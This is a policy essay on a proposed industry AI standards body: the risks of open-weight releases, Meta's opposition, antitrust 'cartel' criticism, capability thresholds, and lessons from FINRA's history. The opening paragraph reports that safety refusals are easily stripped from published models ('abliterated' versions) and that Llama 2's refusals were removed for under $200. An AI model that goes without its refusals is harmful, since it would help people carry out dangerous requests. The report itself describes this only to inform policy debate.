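Safeguards are easy to remove once a model's weights are published. People make "abliterated" versions of open-weight models, which no longer refuse harmful requests, and share them on sites such as Hugging Face. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit, removed the refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

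The more companies that can each publish a dangerous model on their own, the more likely it is that one of them will, a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose four companies can build a model that helps people make a biological weapon, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 19%. If a pause or the passage of time raises the number of companies to twelve, the chance is 46%. The real figure for twelve could be much higher, since some of the newcomers would be companies whose business is publishing models, and one company that publishes everything adds more risk than ten that occasionally make a mistake.

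Bostrom and his co-authors advise deferring to the group, but this advice is harder to apply to AI companies, because those that keep their models closed make money by doing so. An open-weight developer can reasonably treat their choice not to release models as only weak evidence that release is dangerous.

Publishing weights also lets customers run a model on their own machines, adapt it, and avoid depending on a few American suppliers. Supporters argue that stripping out the refusals helps security researchers understand how models behave. Flick found this plausible but thought the harm outweighed the benefit. Which is greater probably depends on the model, and a company can't undo publication if it judges wrongly.

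Recombinant DNA work also spread from a few laboratories in 1974 to thousands, but this took years because most newcomers had to learn the technique at the bench. Nearly everyone who could do the paused experiments joined the pause, and the rules were ready before most newcomers arrived. Most newcomers also depended on a funder that could punish them for breaking the rules.

Anyone with suitable computers can use a published AI model immediately. If the followers stay four months behind, the leaders have only four months to prepare before everyone else has the same capability. Helen Toner of Georgetown University has called this interval an "adaptation buffer". A company that has found a new way to break into computers could use that time to help software makers fix their weaknesses before the method becomes common. A short pause could still do some good if companies used it for such work,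 even if the outsiders never joined.

### Who would belong to the Authority?

Like the biologists of 1974, the planners of the Standards Authority have to decide whose work their rules should cover. Li reports that, besides Meta, they expected to leave many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments, but could include any of these companies if their models became capable enough. The Authority would set the benchmarks for deciding this, so a company could come under standards that its competitors had written before it joined.

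The planners considered well-known people from outside the three companies for chief executive, chair and other senior posts. They included Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Some had not yet been approached. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had contacted Krishnan and Prabhakar.

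The possible scientific advisers were less independent. Beth Barnes runs METR, which has evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI and might need the Authority to certify it as an auditor. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre. Both are well qualified, and most people who know frontier AI well enough to judge it have worked for or with the leading companies.

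### Why Meta is outside

Meta could easily afford to join, but Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta's position is that each company should be responsible for its own products, with no private or public body governing the industry. Meta opposes the plan, but none of the three companies is known to have formally offered it membership.

Meta has joined other agreements, including the Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord. The accord lets each company choose its own auditor and controls, which fits Zuckerberg's view. The Authority would take some of those decisions away and let three of Meta's competitors decide what Meta's models must pass. Meta received lower safety grades than all three in July.

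Some of Meta's leaders sound more worried about the danger of AI than others. In November Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control over AI that improves itself without limits, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. He called for urgent progress on safety and security. A company can therefore share its rivals' worry about AI and still refuse the remedy they propose.

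If Meta stays outside, it could gain customers whenever the Authority's tests delay a member's product. Selten's model gives a firm outside a cartel the same advantage. Meta's delay of its Muse model suggests it would hold back some releases, but the members would have to trust Meta to do so.

### The charge of digging a moat

Critics also accuse the leading companies of using safety to protect their position. Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, likened their requests to moat-digging and thought they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He was suspicious of the combination of new regulation, which can burden newcomers, and an antitrust exemption, which would let the established companies cooperate.

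Regulation can protect large companies even if every company faces the same rule. If an outside audit costs $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. The large company might support the audit purely because it hurts the small one.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the American leaders of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, thought the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer, since Cohere competes with the three companies. Its safety policy was also the weakest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored. But in November Cohere signed the Paris call with OpenAI and Anthropic,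 and the text is still open to new signatories, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. This is consistent with his claim that he objects to who controls the rules and not to having them.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, also warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". He accepted that many of their safety concerns are sincere, but thought the companies were commercially vulnerable because cheaper models were catching up. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of the calls for pacing "very suspicious", because Chinese models were then undercutting American ones on price.

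The Center for Democracy & Technology was worried about both who would write the rules and what they would cover. Broadband Breakfast reports that the center warned in a September paper of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and of "regulatory moats". The center also pointed out that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harm to civil rights. Even an Authority that did its job perfectly could ignore a model that helps landlords discriminate.

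Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, proposed another kind of private regulator before anyone suggested the Authority. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that the government should license private bodies to set and enforce standards. Developers could choose whether to join one, and those that did would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The government could withdraw the licence of a body that did its job badly. Unlike the Authority, these bodies would be licensed and would compete with each other. Competition would make it harder for three companies to control the rules, but the bodies might also attract members by being lenient.

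### What the companies reply

The companies have responded to parts of this criticism. Amodei's waiver would be narrow, and OpenAI has said it doesn't need a waiver to discuss safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, also called for the US government to set formal standards and create a regulator, which would take the final decision away from the companies. Hassabis defended industry funding, arguing that testing the most powerful models requires expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

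The companies have also accepted setbacks that they would not need to accept just to keep competitors out. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training its next model, although no rule made their smaller competitors do the same. But PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies have asked whether even limited antitrust protection would strengthen the largest firms. It might, because the members could learn from each other's safety work while other companies had to repeat it.

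Companies that sincerely want a safe industry can still write a test around the methods they already use, because they know those methods best. Li also reports a more basic doubt from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum. This person thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

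### Would thresholds answer the charge?

A threshold can spare small companies the cost of rules meant for the largest. Illinois's audit law, for example, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $5 million audit would cost any developer the law covers less than 1% of its annual revenue.

A threshold that spares small companies can exempt those most likely to undercut the agreement. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 with about 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 threshold. R1 still came close to o1's performance. A rule based on revenue would miss any company that gives its models away.

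The Authority could base its threshold on what a model can do, as its planners seem to intend. This is better for safety, because a model that can help someone break into a bank is equally dangerous whoever built it. It also exempts developers of weaker models, whatever their size. But if the threshold stayed at the level of today's best models, open-weight developers would cross it in about four months. If it rose with the frontier, they would never cross it, and the Authority would not address dangerous abilities once they became common.

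A fixed capability threshold is the better choice if the Authority also makes its tests inexpensive. The large members could pay for testing in proportion to their revenue, and the Authority could publish its methods so that small developers could prepare. This would weaken the complaint about cost, but it would not answer Gomez's question about who writes the rules.

### Would outside board members?

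*AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, published on Mondaq, advises companies that cooperate on safety to adopt safeguards on participation and governance, and to check whether the project would exclude others. Giving outsiders seats on the board is an obvious safeguard. FINRA, on which the Authority is modeled, has more public members than industry members on its board and reserves three seats for small brokerage firms.

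This balance at FINRA grew out of a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which regulated the dealers who traded shares on the Nasdaq market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the NASD had failed to police the dealers because they had too much influence over it. The NASD had also been harsh toward firms whose trading cut into the dealers' profits, including when those firms applied for membership.

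The Commission made the NASD give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry. This history supports the critics, because the NASD had favoured its most powerful members over their challengers. The change also happened only because the Commission had the power to impose it. The Standards Authority could copy FINRA's board from the start, but no agency could overrule the three companies if they later changed it. The companies would also supply most of the money, and a director who can't replace a lost budget has limited power to refuse them.

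Board seats for outsiders would help most if they went to people with something to lose from bad rules. An open-weight developer would notice if a test favoured closed models, and a bank or hospital that buys AI would object to a test that left out its problems. A famous politician might not notice either flaw. Outside directors would do less to stop companies outside the agreement from undercutting it. Cohere and Mistral may want a say, but Meta and the largest Chinese developers are the most likely to overtake the leaders during a long pause. Zuckerberg objects to having any such body, so a board seat may not persuade him. Chinese developers are unlikely to accept an American body's decisions unless their own government has agreed to something similar.
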